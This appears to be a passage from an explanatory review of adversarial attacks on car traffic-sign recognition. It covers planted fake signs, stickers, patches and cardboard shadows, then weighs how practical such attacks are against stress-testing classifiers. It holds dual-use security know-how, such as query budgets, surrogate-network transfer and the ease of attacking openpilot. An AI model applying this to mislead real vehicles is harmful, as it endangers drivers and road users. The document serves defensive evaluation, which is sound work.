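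In 2025, Ma and colleagues planted false signs that resemble street art or advertisements. Only 21% of 121 people took them for real signs. Two production cars were driven past them, and in 97% of runs overall the car displayed a 5 km/h speed limit or a "children crossing" warning. This high rate fits the idea that a car's memory helps an attacker who plants a sign. The team moved the cars away between runs to clear that memory, so one false detection could not count twice.

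Stickers can hide a sign from a production car, as can retroreflective patches, which worked at night in most runs. None of the experiments on production cars described here used a shadow on a sign. Strips of sunlight on a road steered a full-size car out of its lane, but that car was running openpilot, which owners add after buying the car.

These studies are experiments, so they cannot show whether anyone has used a shadow to attack a car in traffic. Such an attack would be hard to recognise because the shadow could be gone within minutes, and a driver who noticed the wrong speed limit on the dashboard would probably blame the software. An investigator would need both the camera footage and the car's record of the sign it displayed.

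### A practical threat or a cheap stress test

Shadows are a credible threat because one cast by a piece of cardboard was enough to cause a consistently wrong speed limit reading outdoors. Production cars are not immune to adversarial examples, and many seem to read signs using only a camera.

An attacker must first find the right shadow. The search needs confidence scores, but the cars that Wang, Xie and colleagues tested displayed only a speed limit, and only after passing the sign. An attacker who bought the same model would therefore get one label per drive and no score. At three minutes per drive, even 91 queries would take four and a half hours, and a search using only labels would usually need many more. The attacker could instead design the shadow on another network and hope that it transfers to the car. The shadow would then have to work in sunshine, on the right part of the car's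 approach to the sign, before it moves.

Someone willing to stand beside a road with a piece of cardboard could also cause the same harm more simply, by covering the sign completely or putting up a false one. A human driver would be more likely to notice either of these than a shadow, so the shadow has an advantage against a supervised car. But the attack usually just makes the car misread the speed limit, and the driver can still see the correct one.

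None of these difficulties applies to a developer, who has the network, its scores and thousands of photographs. A successful attack takes about a hundred predictions per picture. Unlike pixel noise, shadows also occur on real signs. When a classifier with 99% accuracy fails because of one triangle of shade, the standard test set did not reveal a weakness that could cause errors without any attacker.

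Present evidence supports using shadows to stress-test classifiers more strongly than it supports treating them as a practical threat to sign recognition. One well-controlled test on a production car could change that. The threat is already more plausible for open-source systems such as openpilot, because an attacker can run the same software at home and query it as often as needed.

A useful stress test would report separate error rates for shadows found by a search and for shadows sampled at random from those that real objects cast. A high error rate on the randomly sampled shadows would be a fault to fix before the car is sold. If only the searched-for shadows caused errors, the developer would have to judge how likely anyone is to search for them.
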